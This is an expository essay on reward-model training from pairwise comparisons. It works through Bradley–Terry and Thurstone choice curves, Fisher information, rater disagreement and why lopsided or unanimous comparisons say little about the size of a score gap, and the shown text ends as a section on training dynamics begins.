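# How little a lopsided pairwise comparison teaches a reward model

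## How a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The scores then guide the training of a language model in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of RLHF from OpenAI's InstructGPT to the open-weight models of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Developers can replace human judgments with automatic rewards where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, but no program can check whether a story is engaging.

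People find comparing easier than grading. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, point out that a 3 out of 10 may mean different things to different people, and that a fixed scale leaves no room for a rater who wants to give a 15. Comparisons avoid both problems, but they don't record the strength of a preference. A rater who finds one response slightly better produces the same data as a rater who finds it vastly better.

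### One choice, from prompt to score

In an invented example, a user asks how hot chicken must be inside before it is safe to eat. Response A gives 74 °C, measured at the thickest part, and Response B gives 50 °C. A rater picks A, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design of the network that learns from such records. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with an extra output layer that produces one number, usually at the last token of the response. Suppose that early in training this network gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.5. The fitted gap, A's score minus B's, is then −0.2. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap into a predicted probability of 0.45 that a rater picks A. The training loss for this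 record is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(fitted gap)

The loss here is 0.80. It would be 0.69 at a fitted gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and only 0.02 at a gap of 4. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which pushes A's score up relative to B's. The push is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the rater preferring B, which starts at 0.55 in this example and would fall to 0.12 by the time the fitted gap reached 2.

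Once trained on many thousands of such records, the reward model scores the language model's responses to prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this two-stage procedure the most successful current approach to steering models towards desired behaviour.

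Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but a response's score is a multiple of the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

### Two models of how raters choose

The logistic function in the loss carries an assumption about raters. Imagine a large pool of them, 88% of whom would pick A. That share is the preference probability of the pair. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has an underlying score r, and that

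P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The true gap is the difference r_A − r_B. Solving the formula for this gap gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, or logit. In the example, the odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, so the true gap is ln(7.3), or about 2 logits.

The Thurstone model replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution function Φ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/s).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average qualities that raters perceive in the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in perceived quality. The true gap is the whole fraction, so it is measured in units of s.

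The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the older model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the observation that someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different days will not always prefer the same one. He therefore treated perceived excellence as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical value, with the judge reporting whichever specimen seems better at the moment. The Bradley–Terry model came out of food tasting. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls being interested in sensory tests, where judges tire quickly and do best with a few samples at a time. The 1952 paper with Terry included a small experiment on roast pork from hogs fed different diets. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 to rate chess players.

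| Preference probability | Odds | True gap, Bradley–Terry (logits) | True gap, Thurstone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.88 | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

The two columns use different units but rise at nearly the same relative rate over most of the range, and Bradley likens choosing between the models to choosing between two standard curves in biological assay. The columns diverge in the tails, where lopsided pairs fall. The logistic distribution has fatter tails, so the Bradley–Terry model infers somewhat larger gaps from proportions close to 0 or 1, as Tsukida and Gupta note.

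### Likelihood and information

If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its heads probability is 0.7, because that value makes the result more probable than any other value would. Reward model training also uses maximum likelihood. The loss, summed over the dataset, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the raters' choices together, so the scores that minimize the loss are those that make the observed choices most probable.

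With many votes on the chicken pair, 88% of them for A, the loss would be lowest at a fitted gap of 2 logits. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that if underlying Bradley–Terry scores exist, the scores that minimise the expected loss reproduce the true preference probabilities. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores exist, and training moves towards the closest set of probabilities that the model can express.

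Fisher information measures how precisely one observation, on average, lets us estimate an unknown quantity. The variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be lower than the inverse of the Fisher information. If each observation carries twice as much information, half as many give the same precision.

Two coins show how much this can vary. Suppose the first lands heads either 50% or 91% of the time, a difference of 2.3 logits. Ten tosses will usually be enough to tell which, with about five heads in one case and nine in the other. Suppose the second lands heads either 99% or 99.9% of the time, which is also a difference of 2.3 logits. Ten tosses come up all heads with probability 0.90 in one case and 0.99 in the other, so a run of ten heads barely helps to choose between them. The run shows that the probability of heads is high but leaves the logit very uncertain, and a reward model's scores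 are in logits.

Thurstone addressed this problem in 1927. He wrote that observed proportions of .99 and .55 "are not equally reliable" and weighted each observation by the reciprocal of its squared standard error, so lopsided comparisons counted for less.

### What preference datasets leave out

Comparisons identify only differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both chicken answers leaves the fitted gap, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged. Tsukida and Gupta compare such a scale to Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the zero point is a convention. Because both responses in a record normally answer the same prompt, the added constant could differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss. So if an answer about chicken scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the comparisons provide no evidence that the answer about chicken is better.

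The score differences are estimated from little data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, and a single vote for A, taken alone, is best fit by an infinite score gap in A's favour. The network can still learn because it gives similar scores to responses with similar features, so evidence from one pair carries over to others.

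One vote per pair also means that nobody observes the preference probability. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists a single annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's dataset of 169,352 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, a dataset built to represent diverse users. The paper's own dataset has 233,319 comparisons and includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets that keep several raters' individual labels and found few.

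When several people judge the same pair, they often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters disagreed on which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases in which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Jha finds that the two expert raters of a MultiPref pair disagree 50.1% of the time, though the scale includes ties, so raters who disagree don't always prefer opposite responses.

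By contrast, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they computed it after keeping only the three labels that agreed best on each pair and discarding pairs where even those three differed widely. Rater training and selection may well have helped, but much of the agreement comes from this filtering. AI raters agree more than people do even without a filter. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 sampled pairs, well above the rate among three doctoral students. This suggests that AI labels produce more lopsided pairs than human labels do, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

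Even a known preference probability can arise in several ways. If 88% of votes go to A, every rater might waver, picking A 88% of the time. Or 88% of raters might always pick A and the rest always B. Or 76% might firmly prefer A while 24% have no preference and split evenly when forced to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish such populations. Repeat judgments by the same rater would distinguish the wavering group from the divided one, and a "no preference" option would identify the indifferent raters.

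For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, and in 68.0% of the 75 comparisons they preferred the same response as before. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but chance could produce that difference in so small a sample. People therefore do sometimes change their judgments, but they also have settled differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trace more than three quarters of disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. The two judges in the 1952 pork tasting also differed. One chose the roast from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10, and pooling their votes hides most of that difference.

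### True gap, fitted gap and stakes

A user asks how to spell "accommodate". Response A is right, response B drops an m, and 88% of raters pick A while the rest overlook the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model the true gap is 2 logits, the same as in the chicken example. The stakes, meaning how much it matters which response the user gets, are much lower here, because the mistake leads to a misspelt word rather than possible food poisoning.

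No amount of data on which response is better can fix this. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof. Two language models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two people can agree on the better response to each prompt and still want different models, because they care about the prompts to different degrees. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only the comparisons must choose the same model for both people, and one of them gets the model they didn't want.

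Pairwise comparisons also measure the true gap in quality only relative to the raters' uncertainty. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example of three handwriting specimens where 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, although the second difference in quality is one and a half times the first. C is harder to judge, so the larger difference doesn't produce a larger majority.

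The fitted gap is the one a trained network produces, and it may not match the true gap. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels from HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. The models gave the response they favoured an average probability of 0.75 on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, and 0.67 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Pairs that divided the raters had fitted gaps similar to those of pairs where raters agreed.

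Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is correct for picking the best of several candidate answers, but in reinforcement learning the sizes of the gaps between scores also shape what the language model learns. Training adjusts one set of weights to raise the average score over many prompts, usually with a penalty for straying from the starting model, so a gap of 6 counts for more than a gap of 2. It therefore matters whether a comparison in which nearly every rater would pick the same response reveals which response is better, how much better it is, or both.

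## The information in one comparison under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

A label, meaning one rater's choice between two responses, has only two possible values, so we can calculate how much information one label gives about the size of the true gap Δ. The calculation requires a choice curve F, which turns Δ into the preference probability. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the general form, in which F is the cumulative distribution function of a random variable symmetric around zero. The usual choices are the logistic and normal curves.

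### The formula for any choice curve

Suppose the true gap in A's favour is Δ, and a rater picks A with probability F(Δ). The log-probability of a label for A is ln F, which changes with Δ at the rate F′/F, where F′ is the slope of F. The log-probability of a label for B is ln(1 − F), which changes at the rate −F′/(1 − F). A label for A therefore raises the estimated gap, and a label for B lowers it. At the true gap these effects cancel on average, because the two rates, weighted by the probabilities of their labels, are F′ and −F′.

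Fisher information is the average of the squared push:

I(Δ) = F × (F′/F)² + (1 − F) × (F′/(1 − F))² = F′(Δ)² / [F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))]

The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use another definition, the negative of the log-likelihood's average curvature, which gives the same number. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) uses a more general formula that also covers ties, graded answers and numerical answers. It reduces to the expression above when there are only two possible answers.

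The numerator of the Fisher information depends on how much the preference probability changes with the reward gap, and the denominator is the variance of the label. Both shrink as a pair becomes lopsided, but the numerator shrinks faster. Under the Bradley–Terry model, widening the gap from 0 to 1 logit raises the preference probability by 23 percentage points, while widening it from 8 to 9 logits raises it by only 0.02 percentage points.

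### Bradley–Terry

The slope of the logistic function is F′ = F(1 − F). Substituting this into the formula cancels one factor of F(1 − F) and leaves

I(Δ) = p(1 − p),

where p is the preference probability. This is greatest, at 0.25, when the raters split evenly.

Information adds across independent labels, so n labels on one pair provide n × I(Δ) and give a standard error of 1/√(n × I(Δ)) at best. A standard error of one logit therefore requires about 1/I(Δ) labels.

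| True gap (logits) | Preference probability | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of one logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.00247 | 405 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.000335 | 2,983 |

Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, write the information in one comparison as 1/(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))², where Δ is the gap in logits. Its reciprocal, e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ), is the number of labels needed for one unit of information. For large gaps the first term dominates, so each further logit multiplies the labels needed by about 2.7, and each further 2.3 logits by about ten.

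A standard error of one logit is a loose target, since it leaves a 95% interval about four logits wide. Halving it takes four times as many labels, or 11,932 for a gap of 8 logits. The label counts in the last column are also somewhat too low, because they come from a large-sample approximation. At 8 logits, 2,983 labels will contain on average one upset, meaning a label for the response that most raters reject. There is a 37% chance that they will contain none, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite.

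The absolute standard error is the better measure for reinforcement learning, which averages scores over many prompts, so an error of one logit has the same effect whether the gap is large or small. If an error of one logit matters less when the gap is 8 than when it is 1, the standard error can instead be measured relative to the gap. A standard error of 25% of the gap takes 81 labels for a gap of 1 logit, 38 for 2 logits, 57 for 4 and 746 for 8. By this measure, very small gaps also need many labels, and moderately lopsided pairs need the fewest.

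In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) find that the information a comparison carries about a reward model's weights is the same factor p(1 − p) multiplied by a term for how much the two responses' features differ. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Bong and Rinaldo note that most published error bounds for the Bradley–Terry model exclude such matches by assuming that every winning probability stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. They consider this unrealistic for large online games, where the best players are vastly better than the worst. Without this assumption, the log-likelihood becomes flatter as the gaps in skill grow, and the usual proofs fail.

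### Thurstone

The slope of the normal distribution function Φ is the normal density φ, so the general formula becomes

I(Δ) = φ(Δ)² / [Φ(Δ)(1 − Φ(Δ))],

with Δ in standard deviations of the difference in perceived quality. At a tie this equals 2/π, or 0.637. That is not comparable with the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.25, because a standard deviation is a larger unit than a logit.

The usual conversion is 1.7 logits to a standard deviation. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, traces the factor to a 1952 derivation by Haley, who found that 1.702 minimizes the largest vertical distance between the logistic and normal curves. With a factor of 1.7, the two models' preference probabilities never differ by more than 0.01. The information about a gap in rescaled units is the Thurstone figure divided by 1.7² (2.89). The last two columns of the next table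 compare the two models at the same rescaled gap.

| True gap (standard deviations) | Information per label | Rescaled gap (logits) | Labels for a standard error of one logit, Thurstone | The same, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 1.7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 3.4 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0146 | 5.1 | 198 | 166 |
| 4 | 0.00057 | 6.8 | 5,110 | 900 |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models roughly agree up to a gap of about 3 standard deviations, but beyond that the Thurstone model requires far more labels. At a gap of 8 rescaled logits, it requires about 95,000 labels, compared with 2,983 under Bradley–Terry.

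The reason is the shape of the tails. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an upset and the information both fall like e^(−Δ). In the Thurstone model, the probability of an upset falls roughly like e^(−Δ²/2)/Δ, and the information is close to Δφ(Δ), so each further standard deviation in the gap divides the information by a larger factor. That factor is 3.3 from 1 to 2 standard deviations, 9 from 2 to 3, and 26 from 3 to 4. The same contrast appears in Han and colleagues' proof that estimated scores are approximately normal. The proof requires the data to grow fast enough to overcome a factor of e^(6M) in the Bradley–Terry model and M⁶e^(3M²) in the Thurstone model, where M is the largest gap between any two items.

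In a study described in Cattelan's review, 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics chose between universities for a semester abroad. London beat Stockholm by 250 to 34, and 19 students expressed no preference. If each of those 19 counts as half a vote for each side, London's share is 86%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.06 standard deviations. The formula then gives about 0.42 for the information per label, so the 303 labels for this pair estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.09. If the true gap had been 4 standard deviations, the standard error with the same 303 students would have been 2.4.

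Most of this loss comes from recording only which response the rater prefers. Han and colleagues also analyse a model in which raters report the perceived difference as a number, with normally distributed noise. In that model the information is the inverse of the noise variance, regardless of the gap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each report carries information of 1, so the second column of the table also gives the share of information that remains when the rater reports only a choice. That share is 64% when the gap is zero and less than 0.06% when it is 4 standard deviations.

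Han and colleagues checked this in simulations with 500 items. When they widened the range of true scores from ±1 to about ±1.8, the average standard error barely changed in the numerical model (0.164 and 0.163) but rose from 0.157 to 0.172 in a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The increase is small because even the wider range contains few very lopsided pairs.

More noise in raters' judgments can also make a lopsided comparison more informative. Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, keep the standard deviation of the noise, s, in the formula instead of setting it to one. If two responses differ in average quality by d, the information about d is φ(d/s)² / [s²Φ(d/s)(1 − Φ(d/s))]. When d is 4 and s is 1, this is 0.00057. When s is 2, it is 0.033, or 58 times as much. When the difference is large,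 raters with steadier judgment almost never make the mistakes that would reveal its size. At a tie, doubling s instead cuts the information to a quarter.

### What near-certainty means

The calculations so far start from a known gap, but a developer can observe only how often raters agree. Converting that rate into a gap requires a choice curve. Going from a 99% to a 99.99% preference doubles the gap under Bradley–Terry, from 4.60 to 9.21 logits, but increases it by 60% under Thurstone, from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations.

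| Preference probability | Bradley–Terry gap (logits) | Thurstone gap × 1.7 | Labels for a standard error of one logit, Bradley–Terry | The same, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 101 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.25 | 1,001 | 255 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 6.32 | 10,001 | 1,844 |

Rescaling aligns the models at 88% but leaves them almost 3 logits apart at 99.99%. No single factor works over the whole range, because the ratio of the Bradley–Terry gap to the Thurstone gap rises as the preference becomes more lopsided. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* (Linacre, 1997) gives this ratio as about 1.6 near a tie, 1.70 at a preference probability of 88% and 1.80 at 96%. The ratio reaches 1.98 at 99% and 2.48 at 99.99%. Tsukida and Gupta instead match the variances of the two distributions, which gives a factor of 1.81.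 With that factor, the rescaled Thurstone gap at 99.99% is still only 6.7 logits.

Haley's criterion permits this because it compares probabilities. At 6.8 rescaled logits, the preference probability is 0.9989 under Bradley–Terry and 0.99997 under Thurstone. These differ by only 0.001, but upsets are 35 times as common under Bradley–Terry.

The Thurstone model requires fewer labels than the Bradley–Terry model in the last two columns but more in the previous table, because the tables hold different quantities fixed. For a given gap in the far tail, the Thurstone model implies fewer upsets, so each comparison provides less information. For a given rate of upsets, it implies a smaller gap, and an error in the measured rate changes that gap by less. A developer who observes 99.9% agreement and assumes the Thurstone model would report a smaller gap and a narrower margin of error because of that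 assumption.

Data on a single pair cannot show whether the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone curve is right, because each can reproduce any preference probability between 0 and 1 exactly, so a test needs at least three responses. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a rule for multiplying odds. If the odds are 7.4 to 1 for A over B and 7.4 to 1 for B over C, they must be about 55 to 1 for A over C, which is a preference probability of 98.2%. The Thurstone model instead adds the two gaps, measured in standard deviations, and predicts 99.1%. Even if a developer knew the first two probabilities exactly, it would take several hundred labels on A against C to distinguish these predictions with any confidence.

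Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The choice between them therefore probably matters little for ranking universities or tennis players, where most comparisons fall in the middle of the curve. It matters more for estimating the size of a gap that nearly all raters agree on, because the models differ most there and upsets are too rare to check them.

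A developer can also train a model on preferences without assuming a curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for a language model, drawing on an econometric literature that began in the 1970s and 1980s. Maximum score estimation, a family of methods from that literature, is robust to a wrong curve, but its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

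### Upsets, surprise and entropy

An upset on a lopsided pair can be very informative, but upsets are rare. Suppose a developer knows that A is better but not whether the gap is 4 or 8 logits. A label for B is 54 times as likely under the smaller gap (1.8% against 0.034%), so a single one would be strong evidence that the gap is 4. A label for A is only 1.02 times as likely under the larger gap, and even if the gap is 4 logits, 98% of labels are for A.

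Fisher information averages over both outcomes. At a gap of 8 logits, upsets account for 99.97% of it, but it is still tiny because only about one label in 3,000 is an upset. The estimate therefore also depends on whether those rare labels are real preferences or labeling mistakes. The Thurstone model gives upsets more weight. At a rescaled gap of 6.8 logits, an upset pushes the estimate down about 2.5 times as hard as it does under Bradley–Terry.

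Entropy is another common measure of how informative a comparison will be. The entropy of a label in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the average surprise of the answer. It is 1 bit at a tie, 0.53 bits at a gap of 2 logits, 0.13 at 4 and 0.0044 at 8. Entropy falls more slowly than Fisher information because upsets become more surprising as they become rarer. At 8 logits a label has 0.44% of the entropy it would have at a tie, but only 0.13% of the Fisher information under the Bradley–Terry model.

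Entropy and p(1 − p) rank pairs with known preference probabilities in the same order, since both peak at one half and fall steadily on either side. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) approximates entropy with p(1 − p) when choosing which items to compare. The substitution would matter if someone added the values, for instance to decide whether ten lopsided pairs are as informative as one near-tied pair.

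Entropy can also be high when the label carries almost no information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who have limited time and may overlook an important difference, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. In the simplest version of the model, the preference probability p is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap that a careful rater would perceive and β measures attention. The Fisher information about Δ is then β²p(1 − p). Suppose Δ is 4 logits and β is 0.1. The raters split 60 to 40, mostly because of inattention, so each label has 0.97 bits of entropy. Its Fisher information is only 0.0024, about the same as for a gap of 6 logits with full attention.

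Raters may differ greatly in attention. In a set of perceptual comparisons, Xing finds that the steepness β of the choice curve varies sixfold across raters. Near a tie, information is proportional to the square of the steepness, so one rater's label could carry 36 times as much information as another's. Xing also proves that when β is unknown, the labels determine only the product βΔ, not the difference Δ itself. The same problem arises in the Thurstone model when the standard deviation s is unknown. Noisy raters therefore help to measure a large difference only if their noise level is known.

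### Which response is better and by how much

A lopsided pair gives little information about the size of the gap, but the same is not necessarily true of the order. The Stanford slides give a measure that can be applied to both. The information gained from a label is the entropy of the answer before the gap is known, minus the average entropy that would remain if the gap were known. The slides describe the ideal comparison as one where the model is uncertain but a human can answer clearly.

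Suppose the gap is 4 logits, but nobody knows which response it favours and both directions are equally likely. The label has 1 bit of entropy beforehand and 0.13 bits once the direction is known, so one label provides 0.87 of the 1 bit needed to identify the direction. Now suppose the direction is known and the gap is equally likely to be 4 or 8 logits. By the same calculation, one label provides 0.008 bits about the size of the gap. A single comparison can therefore nearly settle which response is better while giving hardly any evidence of how much better it is.

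The order also doesn't depend on the exact choice curve. With any increasing curve that is symmetric around zero, most raters prefer A exactly when the true gap favours A. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated preferences that followed a linear curve, although most of the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Performance dropped significantly for most of them. One that estimates the difference in value between two policies got worse but still learned useful behaviour. According to the paper, this was because the sign of its estimates remained accurate, although their size could be arbitrary.

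Raters without any noise would always pick the better response, so reward gaps of 0.1 and 10 would produce identical labels, and the data would reveal only the order of the responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a scaling law for optimizing a learned reward under such preferences and proves that the same law holds when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that setting, the information about gap sizes in noisy labels doesn't change the form of the law.

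Unlike lopsided pairs, near-tied pairs need few labels for a rough estimate of the gap but many to show which response is better. If the true gap is 0.1 logits, 52.5% of raters prefer the better response. Four labels are enough for a standard error of one logit, but about 1,100 are needed for the majority to have a 95% chance of favoring the better response. Xing shows that this larger number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 logits would need about 4,300 labels.

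## What sets the score gap when raters always agree

Suppose ten raters compare the two chicken answers and all ten pick A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that result is σ(Δ)^10, where Δ is the true score gap. The probability is 0.04 for a gap of 1 logit, 0.28 for 2, 0.83 for 4 and 0.997 for 8. A larger gap always makes the ten votes more probable, so no finite gap maximizes the likelihood and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. If one of the ten raters had picked B, the estimate would be ln 9, or 2.2 logits.

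The Thurstone model has the same problem, because Φ(Δ)^10 also rises towards 1 without reaching it. Ten raters can also all agree without a large gap. At 2 logits, where 12% of raters prefer B, all ten pick A more than a quarter of the time.

### When comparisons give a finite estimate

A response that appears in several comparisons can get a finite score even if it won every vote against one rival. Bong and Rinaldo credit Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 with proving that scores are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

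Suppose A beats B in nine votes out of ten, B beats C in nine out of ten, and A beats C in all ten. The condition holds because C beat B once and B beat A once. The maximum-likelihood gap between A and C is then about 4.6 logits, although C never beat A. Without B's one win over A, A would be unbeaten, so any increase in A's score would make the votes more probable, and the estimate would again be infinite.

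Bong and Rinaldo also calculate how much data makes the condition likely to hold. Their theorem implies that, if raters compare every pair of d items equally often, a sufficient number of comparisons is (d − 1) ln d divided by the Fisher information of the most lopsided pair. The condition then fails with probability at most 2/√d. For 100 responses, that probability is at most 20%, and the number of comparisons is about 26,000 if the scores span 4 logits and about 1.4 million if they span 8. Smaller datasets may also work, because the theorem doesn't show that this many comparisons are necessary.

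Simulations show how abruptly the estimates break down as the true scores spread out. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, divided about 100 items into five groups and compared each item once with every other item in its own and neighbouring groups. With true scores spanning 2.3 logits, the condition held in essentially all of 10,000 runs. It failed in 4% of runs at a span of 3.5 logits and in 37% at 4.6. With ten smaller groups, and so about half as many comparisons, the failure rates at the same three spans were 5%, 41% and 88%.

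A preference dataset is far sparser than this. When each response appears in only one comparison, it has either no losses or no wins, so the condition fails for every prompt. If a reward model gives such a pair a finite score gap, something other than the likelihood of that pair's label must be keeping the gap finite.

### How psychometricians handled 100% to 0% judgments

Psychologists faced this problem long before reward models existed, because Thurstone's model converts a proportion of 100% to an infinite difference. Gulliksen (1955), in *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data*, gave a procedure that works even when the table of comparisons has gaps. According to the abstract, experimenters could therefore use stimuli covering a wide range, even if many judgments were 100% to 0%.

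Kaiser and Serlin (1978), in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, choose the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the observed differences, counting only pairs that have an observation. An analyst can therefore leave a unanimous pair blank and estimate its gap from other pairs. A solution exists whenever chains of observed differences connect all the items. If every unanimous pair is blank, each link in these chains has wins in both directions, so the Zermelo–Ford condition also holds. But blanking a pair on which 300 people agreed discards the evidence that its gap is large.

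Kaiser and Serlin also rate football teams by coding each win as a difference of +1, which keeps every rating finite. They remark that if they had added the University of Southern California, whose only game against the listed teams was a win over Notre Dame, its rating would have been exactly one point above Notre Dame's, and that gap would have come entirely from the coding.

Linacre (1998), in *Paired Comparison*, compared several such conventions on college basketball. By the end of November 1998, 35 of 87 teams had only wins or only losses. Three weeks later, all 87 had at least one of each, so Linacre could check the early ratings against later ones that needed no adjustment.

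| Treatment of the early results | Correlation with later ratings | Spread of the early ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.3 of a game to the other side in each one-sided record | 0.59 | Much too wide |
| Give every team half a win and half a loss against an average team | 0.67 | Too narrow |
| Give every team a loss to a team 5 logits above average and a win over one 5 logits below | 0.71 | Slightly too wide |

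With 87 teams, chance could explain the difference between the last two correlations. The spreads differ more clearly, and they depend on the imaginary games. Under the first treatment, an unbeaten team always scores about one logit above a team with one loss and a similar schedule, no matter how many games the two have played.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that if all observers give the same response, nobody can reliably estimate how far apart the two items' scores are. To reduce errors when there are few observers, their software for image-quality studies adds a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which scores are plausible.

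### A lower bound without an upper bound

Unanimous labels rule out small gaps. If the gap were 1 logit, ten out of ten votes for A would be improbable. The usual 95% bound excludes any gap that would produce such unanimity less than 5% of the time, so for n labels, the smallest gap it allows is the Δ that solves σ(Δ)^n = 0.05.

| Unanimous labels | Smallest preference probability | Bradley–Terry lower bound (logits) | Thurstone lower bound (standard deviations) |
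|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | −2.94 | −1.64 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 3.49 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 5.81 | 2.75 |

By this standard, a single label for A is compatible with 95% of raters preferring B, and excluding a tie takes five unanimous labels. For a larger number of labels n, the Bradley–Terry bound is close to ln(n/3). Every tenfold increase in labels therefore raises it by about 2.3 logits, and a bound of 8 logits requires about 9,000 unanimous labels. The calculation assumes that the labels are independent, so ten labels from ten copies of the same AI rater may provide little more evidence than one.

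Unanimous labels give no upper bound on the score gap, however many there are, because a larger gap always makes them more probable. For example, 1,000 votes for A are more probable under a gap of 50 logits than under a gap of 6. An upper bound has to come from an assumption. Pukdee and colleagues, for instance, assume bounded scores when they bound the error of a learned reward. Under that assumption, the best-fitting scores for a single unanimous pair would be at the two ends of the permitted range.

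### How the fitted gap grows during training

Training a neural network takes a finite number of steps, so the fitted gap stays finite. Its final size depends on how fast it grows and what stops its growth.

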